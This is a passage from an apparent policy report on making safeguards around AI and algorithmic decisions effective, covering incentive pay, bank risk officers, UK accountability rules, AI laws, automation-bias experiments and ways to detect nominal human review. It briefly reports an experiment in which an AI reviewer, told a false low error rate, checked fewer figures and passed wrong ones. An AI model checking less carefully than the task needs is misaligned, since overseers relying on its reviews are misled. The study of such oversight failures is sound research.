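| 8 | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | Any split of 8 hours | Any split of 8 hours |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Raising the pay for care from 2 to 7 achieves nothing. Real employees are less extreme, because they have professional pride and worry about their reputations. Care can also increase output, for instance when an officer who has read a file properly writes the decision letter faster. The more the two tasks help each other, the safer it is to reward output.

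One remedy is to measure care and pay as much for it as for processing. If both earn 8, the officer doesn't mind how she divides her day, so the bank can ask for five hours of processing and three of checking. But someone has to measure her care, perhaps by rechecking a sample of her files. Her pay then depends partly on which files are sampled, and a cautious employee will want a higher wage to accept that risk. A cheap measure, such as how long she keeps each file open, is easy to game.

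The other remedy is to weaken the reward for output. If the bank can't measure care at all, *b* is zero, and *a* has to fall to zero too. In the example the officer would then do nothing, because every hour is a burden to her. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, more realistically, that people will do some work for a fixed wage. Suppose the officer is happiest working five hours, so her cost is (*x* + *z* − 5)²/2. She works eight hours and checks nothing if she gets a bonus of 3 for output, whereas on a fixed wage she works five hours and divides them as the bank asks.

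The bank gives up three hours of work to get the checking done, which is worthwhile if the checking matters enough. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the job is worthless unless the unmeasured task is done.

They also suggest splitting the job so that one person does the easily measured tasks and another does the rest. A bank could pay its salespeople commission and its reviewers a salary. NaviHealth did nearly the opposite when it gave a numerical target to the case managers who prepared files for review. Meta's cap on lost revenue and Amazon's goal for AI use also set a number for only one part of the work.

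### An experiment with loan officers

*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2011) tested several pay schemes on 206 loan officers from Indian banks. The officers assessed real small-business loan applications that a lender had already processed, so the researchers knew which loans had gone bad. Each session contained six applications: four from borrowers who had repaid, one from a borrower who had defaulted and one that the lender had turned down. The officers did not know these proportions.

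Cole and colleagues randomly assigned each officer one of three main schemes for each session. The amounts are in rupees, and a typical participant earned about 125 rupees an hour. The last column shows what the payments imply for an officer who cares only about money.

| Scheme | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Declined | Approve if the chance of repayment is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
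| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Reward and penalty | 50 | −100 | 0 | 67% |
| Volume bonus | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0% |

Officers approved 71% of applications under the baseline and about 8 percentage points more with the volume bonus, accepting more of both the good and the bad loans. With the reward and penalty, they were 11 percentage points less likely than under the baseline to approve a loan that later defaulted, and their total lending hardly fell. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, or nearly 3% of a typical loan.

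The penalty also made officers examine applications more closely. In some sessions they had to pay 3 rupees to open each additional section of a file, and those facing the penalty opened about one more section per application.

Officers on the volume bonus still rejected some loans, although pure self-interest would predict that they approve everything. Cole and colleagues think concern for their careers and reputations held them back. The bonus affected officers' judgement as well as their decisions. They gave each applicant a risk rating, which nobody reviewed and which had no effect on the officers' pay. With the volume bonus, they rated the same loans 0.16 standard deviations safer. They may have looked less carefully and missed warning signs, or persuaded themselves that loans they wanted to approve were sound. Either way, a manager who relied on the ratings would have thought the portfolio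 was getting safer while it was getting worse.

### Risk managers with rank

Another approach leaves the traders' and salespeople's pay alone and strengthens the people who check them. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 listed US banking groups, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They scored each group's risk management every year on six points:

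- whether it had a chief risk officer,
- whether that person was an executive officer,
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives,
- how their pay compared with the chief executive's,
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience,
- whether the committee met more often than average.

They measured danger by "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. Banks with higher scores before the 2008 financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during it. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank only with itself.

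A cautious bank might both hire a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would have little to do with the lower risk. Some evidence supports this explanation. Banks that suffered badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk management more than others afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that changing attitudes could not explain the whole link, but they admit that the two explanations are very difficult to separate.

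The components of the score matter for anyone copying the idea, because appointing a risk officer is easier than giving that officer senior status. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, but in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives. A company could likewise appoint a head of AI safety but rank the post below its product managers.

### From banks to AI

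Two findings probably apply to AI as well. Paying for volume makes experienced professionals less careful, and people who check others' work need enough standing to be heard. But the loan officers in India worked without AI recommendations, so the experiment can't show whether a penalty for mistakes would overcome automation bias.

Paying for results is harder to apply elsewhere because the company has to be able to see how decisions turned out. In the Indian lender's data, more than 90% of the defaults happened within five months. Wrongful insurance denials and job rejections often leave no comparable record of the mistake, so a company that wanted to reward accurate reviews would first have to pay for independent checks.

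The banking studies also measured losses to the bank. A chief risk officer who protects shareholders from a collapse in the share price has less reason to worry about harm to outsiders. At Meta, such an officer might have weighed the income from scam ads against the likely fines and recommended doing nothing. An AI company that wants to protect the public would have to make harm to users an explicit part of the risk officer's job.

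### Deferred pay and clawback

A bonus can reward a decision before anyone knows how it turned out. Banks deal with this by deferring part of the payment. Suppose a bank awards a manager a £100,000 bonus, paying £40,000 now and holding back £60,000 for four years. If serious problems emerge in the second year, the bank can cancel the £60,000, which British regulators call "malus". Taking back the £40,000 already paid is "clawback". After the London Whale losses, JPMorgan recovered or cancelled about two years' pay from several of the people responsible, according to its task force.

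Cole and colleagues found that delaying a bonus weakens the behaviour it encourages. When officers received the reward and penalty immediately, they opened 1.2 more paid sections per file than under the baseline. When they had to wait three months for the same payments, they opened 0.5 fewer. But deferring the volume bonus seemed to improve the loans they approved. A company should be cautious about delaying a reward for careful work, but delaying a sales bonus may help even if the company never cancels the bonus.

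The researchers imitated clawback by giving some officers 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. Screening increased slightly, but the change was not statistically significant, and profits barely changed. The stake was about $4.50, so the result is weak evidence of how an executive would respond to the risk of losing several years' bonuses.

British banks do use these powers. They reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut a responsible person's variable pay, according to the *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers. The figures don't show whether the cuts deter anyone. The evidence for capping bonuses is no better. Britain dropped the EU's bonus cap in October 2023, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects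 Bank Risk and Value* (2025) describes a lack of evidence that pay restrictions are necessary or sufficient to limit bank risk.

Deferred bonuses work only if the harm surfaces before the final payment, which could be a problem for AI. The 2023 lawsuit over nH Predict, for example, is still unresolved. A company could avoid the wait by tying clawback to the bypass. If an audit finds that a manager launched a model without the required validation, the manager would lose the bonus even if no one was hurt.

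### Named responsibility in British banks

Taking back a bonus requires knowing who was responsible. After the 2008 crisis, a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. It argued that responsibility must rest with individuals, because otherwise no one is held accountable.

The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime has covered banks since March 2016 and now applies to most financial firms. It has three main parts:

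1. Senior managers need a regulator's approval and a written statement of what they are responsible for. If something goes wrong in their area, the regulator can ask whether they took reasonable steps to prevent it.
2. The firm itself must certify every year that other staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.
3. Basic conduct rules, such as acting with integrity, apply to nearly everyone.

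In the imaginary bank from the beginning of the report, the statements would show which executive is responsible for the lending software. The head of lending could still raise the limit from 8% to 12%, but the named executive could not later claim that someone else was responsible.

In the PRA's survey, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had changed behaviour for the better. Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the survey covered less than 10% of regulated firms. A bigger problem is that the regulator ran the survey, and few firms will tell their regulator that its flagship policy has failed. The PRA urges caution for this reason. It also cites a survey of bank employees, in which the share who thought their leaders took responsibility rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is mildly encouraging, but the survey had no comparison group and the mix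 of banks changed.

Punishment has been rare. Firms must tell the regulator when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notices about senior managers, who held about 7,850 posts. Lawther (2020), in *Is the Senior Managers & Certification Regime ‘fit for purpose’?*, reports that the other main regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), had opened 34 investigations and imposed one fine by September 2020.

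These numbers could be low because the regime prevents misconduct or because nobody enforces it. Senior insiders interviewed for *Accountability in UK Financial Services* (Hickman and Brener, 2024) disagreed about which. A later article, *The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context* (Hickman and Brener, 2025), reports that interviewees thought firms had made an intense effort in 2016 and that regulators' attention had since moved on. They broadly agreed that record-keeping and accountability had improved, but not that culture had.

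### Employees who report problems

Much of what outsiders know about Meta, naviHealth, Amazon and OpenAI comes from current and former employees or leaked documents. Often only people inside an organisation can tell whether a review is real or nominal, and they risk their jobs by reporting a nominal one.

British banks must make a senior manager responsible for how well their whistleblowing arrangements work. The best-known penalty under the regime came in 2018, when the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job.

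California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of catastrophe at the companies that develop them. They can report a serious danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

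These protections mostly cover illegal acts and extreme dangers, but many bypasses break no rule. A case manager who complains that a target makes doctors' reviews pointless may be describing something lawful. SB 53 would not help, because it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can fill this gap by protecting anyone who reports that a safeguard isn't affecting decisions, even if no law requires the safeguard.

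### Laws that assign responsibility for AI

The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system, as well as on the companies that build it. For high-risk uses, such as hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who has ninety seconds per file arguably lacks that support, so some organisations whose reviews are nominal could be in breach of this duty.

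These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

American states have concentrated on the developers of the most capable models:

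| Law | Main duties for large developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year, from 2028 | January 2027 |

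New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Morrison Foerster's July 2026 article *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require audits of such companies.

SB 53 comes closest to penalising a bypass directly. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. However, the developer writes the framework and may still loosen it, though it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

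All the duties described here fall on companies rather than individuals, unlike the British statements of responsibility. A fine that shareholders pay may not affect the executive who overruled the testers. The state laws would also not cover most of the seven cases, because they apply to insurers, employers and advertising platforms only if those companies also develop frontier models.

### Objections to personal liability

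Copying the British regime would have drawbacks, and one complaint is that it produces paperwork. Critics in a survey described in UK Finance's *SMCR* thought it had made firms focus on recording decisions rather than on their wider culture. According to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms told the government that yearly certification meant thousands of individual assessments, and several said the certificate had become a formality.

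The government plans to halve the regime's burden while keeping senior managers accountable. It would remove certification from the statute and leave regulators to design something lighter. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) made a first set of smaller changes, most of which took effect in April. The larger ones need new legislation, which the government announced in May, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6* (2026). Separating accountability from certification is sensible, although firms that complain about paperwork have an interest in having less of it. A one-page record of who can approve an override is probably more useful than a large number of annual certificates.

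Personal liability might also make managers too cautious. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees described a "cover your back" mentality in which managers call their lawyers and avoid risk. Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that a survey of 60 senior managers found banks more careful than before. This greater care was partly intended. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, based on interviews at 15 firms, found that an early culture of fear had largely disappeared. Firms had tightened their approval of new products, which the FCA did not consider bad if they got the balance right.

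These incentives are hard to balance. In the multitask example, paying slightly more for care than for output stops all output. A bank manager who risks personal ruin over a bad loan but nothing over a wrongful refusal will prefer to refuse, and applicants like the baker will lose out. Making managers liable for ignoring a safeguard, rather than for every bad outcome, is less likely to have this effect, because those who follow the procedure can safely approve reasonable risks.

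Some also feared that good people would refuse senior jobs. When the regime began, Business Recorder's *Bankers jostle to be junior as UK accountability rules kick in* reported that some bankers were avoiding management roles or playing down their importance. Eight years later, Hickman and Brener's interviewees generally saw little effect on recruitment, although the regime had put off some candidates for non-executive posts.

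Finally, senior managers may protect themselves by shifting blame to their juniors. The PRA received 104 misconduct notices about certified staff, compared with 16 about senior managers. This could reflect blame moving downwards, but there are also far more certified staff to discipline. The regime tries to prevent blame-shifting by holding senior managers responsible for delegating sensibly, so they can't escape accountability simply by handing over a task.

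The AI Act offers less protection against this. It requires deployers to assign oversight to particular people, who could then be blamed for failures they had little control over, a position Elish calls the "moral crumple zone". An employer could reduce this risk by recording who set the reviewer's quota as well as who reviewed the file.

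## Changing workflows so that safeguards affect decisions

A loan officer with every reason to be careful still needs time to read the file and the power to change the result, and changes to the workflow can provide both. Each kind of bypass calls for a different change, and researchers have tested few of these changes outside human review.

### Stop authority and override records

The main protection against overrides is stop authority. At the imaginary bank, it could work like this:

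1. Before testing starts, the bank lists the results that block a launch, such as a failed validation.
2. A blocking result halts the launch automatically, so no junior employee has to raise an objection.
3. Only someone outside the lending unit can lift the block.
4. That person records the reason, the evidence, the limits on the exception and the date it ends.
5. Auditors later compare the exceptions with how the loans turned out.

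Organisations can easily ignore advisers who have no power to change how an algorithm is used. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions.

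Reviewers who want to reverse a machine's recommendation need protection too. Poland's employment service formally allowed advisers to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Requiring reasons only for reversals can backfire, because confirming is then less work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. The bank could ask for a one-sentence reason for both confirmations and reversals, or for reasons in a random sample of confirmations.

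Some public agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) lists both among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Records are still worth keeping because auditors can't examine unrecorded overrides.

### Changed limits, excluded systems and unapproved tools

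Retuning a safeguard should require independent approval. When the head of lending proposes raising the limit from 8% to 12%, the software should keep the old limit until a validator agrees. The validator reruns last year's applications under both limits, counts the decisions that change, and asks what new evidence about risk prompted the request. If there is none, the old limit stays. If the evidence is good, the new limit applies for six months and then lapses unless the validator renews it. The same rule should cover replacement models, such as the one that halved JPMorgan's measured risk.

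To stop units from leaving systems out of scope, the bank needs an inventory of every system that scores, ranks, filters or recommends, including those it considers exempt. It can use purchase records and network logs to find systems that a unit forgot to report. Someone outside the unit then checks a random sample of the exemptions. If all 30 in the sample are justified, the checker can be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of all exemptions are wrong. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, the checker would need a sample of about 300, again with every exemption justified.

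Speakers at a June 2024 workshop, summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), favoured similar ideas. David Bates of Harvard praised the health care provider Kaiser Permanente for cataloguing its AI, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that organisations using potentially harmful AI should appoint a chief AI officer. These were expert opinions, and the speakers did not present tests of either measure.

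To address off-system use, a company can provide an approved tool that staff would choose anyway. It can ask employees which tasks they use public chatbots for, let some of them try the replacement before the company buys it, and answer requests for new tools within days. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that management's rules take effect only to the extent that they become part of everyday practice. He uses two case studies to describe different ways of organising work with AI, but does not test which works best.

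### Experiments on catching AI errors

Human review has more evidence behind it, and much of that evidence is discouraging. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results:

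| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got most of the misleading cases wrong. The tool was simulated, so the figures do not measure how often such errors happen in hospitals.

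Two experiments from 2026 found weaker effects. In one, *Stuck on Suggestions*, medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. They abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the radiologists' figures.

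*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested members of the public and cadets at the US Military Academy on an identification task. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, so a reviewer who trusts the machine less will not necessarily make better decisions.

Feedback seems to help people judge when to trust an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted a reliably helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.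 Many workplace reviewers likewise never learn how their cases turned out.

Better displays have helped less. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of presenting an AI agent's work. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites another study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence about the specific work. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the review works.

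The largest study of professionals is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, who recruited 1,411 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone, with a fair AI, or with an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned that relying on the biased AI could lead to discrimination, but participants followed it as readily as the fair one, and it shifted their choices against women and Italians. Some participants also overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

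In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people were interviewed, but their answers suggest that reviewers may resist a biased recommendation only if their employer clearly wants them to.

Most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks like these, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). An employer's own reviewers may miss errors at a different rate, which is a good reason to test them.

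### Ben Green's objection to required oversight

Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies on the oversight of government algorithms and argued that requiring human oversight can do harm. In his view, people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, but the requirement still reassures officials and the public, so agencies adopt algorithms that nobody would trust without oversight. He also argued that when one fails, its operator takes the blame instead of the leaders who chose it.

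One of his examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green points out that the score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, which raises all the court's worries about accuracy again. In another example, Detroit's police chief blamed a sloppy investigation for a wrongful arrest that followed a false facial recognition match. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

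Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it, show evidence that people can oversee it, and obtain public approval.

Defenders of oversight reply that it can work under the right conditions. The EDPS accepts many of the same criticisms but sets four requirements for overseers: a way to intervene, enough information, real authority, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says effective oversight depends on detectable errors, overseers able to spot them, and interventions that work. Herrmann goes further, arguing that an organisation may choose a less reliable AI if it adds strict human oversight, an arrangement Green distrusts.

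The replies describe what good oversight needs but do not show that organisations usually provide it. Gaudeul and colleagues' results support Green, because warning professionals about bias did not make them resist it, while the feedback experiments support the other side. Green accepts that better design might help, for instance by asking people to decide before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

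The two sides would disagree less if organisations measured how well their own reviewers perform, since Green would accept oversight backed by evidence. He would still object that catching a surveillance system's errors does not make it acceptable if it violates people's rights even when it works perfectly.

### How to detect nominal review

A simple calculation can expose some nominal reviews. If a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and reviewers change a share *r* of its results, then

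share of errors caught ≤ *r* ÷ *e*.

If the model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers change 0.5% of its decisions, they catch at most five of the 100 errors in every 1,000 decisions. To estimate the model's error rate, the organisation can have experts decide a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output.

Reviewers who often change an algorithm's decisions may be changing the wrong ones, so a high rate of changes does not prove that a review is good. Green criticises official guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight.

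Planted cases measure a review more directly:

1. Experts take old cases with known answers and alter some of them so that the model's recommendation is wrong.
2. A manager mixes these into the normal queue, together with planted cases in which the recommendation is right.
3. The software prevents decisions on planted cases from taking effect.
4. The manager counts how many errors reviewers catch and how many correct recommendations they wrongly change.
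5. Reviewers soon learn the right answers, which gives them the feedback that Jones and colleagues found so important.

Small tests are imprecise. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 planted errors, the margin falls to about ten points. These tests are therefore better for judging a team's process than for ranking individuals.

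The planted errors should also include missing information. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. For each of the seven that every system missed, Litvak had deleted something from the paper. Human reviewers may also find missing information harder to notice. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system that objected to every sentence could have scored well.

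Reviewers' beliefs about a model also matter. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), one AI checked another's drafts, each containing nine figures. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures than when it knew the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts rather than none. People may react differently, but the result is a reason to tell reviewers how often the model is wrong.

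### Blind second reviews and minimum time

In a blind second review, another person decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the two reviews gives an estimate of what both missed. Say the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24 errors, or 75%, so the 30 errors are probably about 75% of the total:

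30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 errors.

Together the reviewers found 36 errors, which leaves about four undetected. The estimate will be too low if some errors are so hard to spot that both reviewers tend to miss them.

The second reviewer should probably be a person. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of scientific papers and found that the points two human reviewers made overlapped by only 3.4%. AI reviewers' points overlapped by 20.9%, so a second AI adds fewer new ones. Overlap would probably be higher for loan files, which give reviewers fewer things to comment on.

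Reviewers also need a minimum amount of time. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is

1 − e^(−*V*/*k*),

where *k* is the average time needed to find an error and e is about 2.718. If *k* is five minutes, the chances are:

| Time per file | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
| 1.5 minutes | 26% |
| 5 minutes | 63% |
| 10 minutes | 86% |
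| 15 minutes | 95% |

The officer with ninety seconds per file would miss about three-quarters of the errors. The bank can estimate *k* by timing careful reviewers on planted cases, then work out how many files a day its staff can handle. If more files than that arrive each day, it needs more reviewers or fewer files.

Targets can undo this planning. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices before they went to welfare recipients. According to the EDPS, many staff sent the notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Time logs can show that a review was impossibly short, as at Cigna, but not that a longer one was careful.

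### Auditing the whole decision

Even excellent reviewers can't help applicants whose files they never see. An audit of the whole decision follows people from the first step to the last and compares groups at each stage. Small gaps can add up across stages. If women's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three stages, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process fails it, with a ratio of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

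In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) used this approach to audit Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The agency's analysts turn employers' vacancies into search terms, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and send employers a shortlist. The audit covered seven stages and about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from 2017 to 2022.

Overall, the process looked fair. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The shortlists told a different story:

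| Vacancies | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 11.74% | 12.12% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 11.87% | 9.00% | 0.76 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 9.45% | 7.43% | 0.79 |

The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records.

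The audit could not establish what caused the gaps. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record whether they did. It also had no record of their search terms, the candidates the search left out, or the reasons for each shortlist. TalentClue's ranking method was secret, and the data did not include candidates' skills or experience.

The audit shows that a fair overall total can hide gaps at particular stages and in particular kinds of job. Galdón-Clavell presents the results as evidence of what an audit of the model alone would miss. That goes a little too far, because the comparison of registered and hired candidates also covers the whole process, and its result was reassuring.

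The result of a single audit can depend on the year it covers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Galdón-Clavell, whose company Eticas sells audits, recommends recording search terms and human decisions, requiring vendors to share evaluation results, and monitoring outcomes continuously. The audit shows why such records would help, but it did not test these measures.

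### The costs of additional checks

Extra checks cause delay, and the amount of review needed is hard to predict from a model's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases.

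Reviewers can also wear out if they see only difficult cases, as they might at a bank that saves time by approving easy applications automatically. Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, told the National Academies workshop about a call centre that had tried something similar. Its workers became more stressed without easy calls to give them a break. Another speaker, Melissa Valentine of Stanford, described a study in which automation left fewer people with enough experience to know when to step in. Leaving some routine cases with reviewers may therefore be worth the extra time.

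New checks give staff new reasons to bypass them. If raising a limit by more than two points needs approval, the head of lending can make four one-point increases instead. An officer who must give reasons can paste the same sentence into every file. Auditors can catch both by adding up small changes and searching for identical explanations.

Punishing reviewers for failing planted cases would encourage them to warn one another about the tests. Banks said at the workshop that rewarding staff for having no accidents can similarly lead them to stop reporting accidents. A manager who uses the test results to fix queues and training gives reviewers less reason to cheat.

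*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) notes that audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. The bank's override log, for example, would hold sensitive facts about the baker and her officer's decisions, so the bank needs to restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it.

### When to repair or remove a safeguard

Some safeguards do more harm than good. Imagine that reviewers catch 60% of a model's errors but also wrongly change 3% of its correct results. Over 10,000 cases, the effect depends on how accurate the model is:

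| Model's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 270 | 330 |
| 5% | 300 | 285 | 15 |
| 1% | 60 | 297 | −237 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, this review is valuable for a poor model and harmful for a very good one. If an organisation keeps the same review while its model improves, the review could become harmful without anyone noticing.

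Repairing a human review makes sense when tests show that reviewers do better with more time, information or feedback. If they still miss most errors, the organisation should replace the review with a more effective safeguard, because a nominal review gives false reassurance. Removing the review does not mean the model should decide alone. Green argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many human overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He would leave decisions mainly to an algorithm only when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little human discretion.

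A year without incidents is not enough evidence to remove a safeguard, especially when failures are rare and severe. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average and missing one adds ten hours of work. Checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 0.85%, and it takes 352 checked drafts in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. If a missed error added 100 hours, the same formula would require about 3,600 drafts.

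Removing a safeguard is the most extreme form of retuning, so it needs the same independent approval. The bank could first drop the check for a random half of its low-risk cases and compare the results with the other half. The lending unit can propose the trial, but someone who does not gain from faster approvals should decide what happens next.
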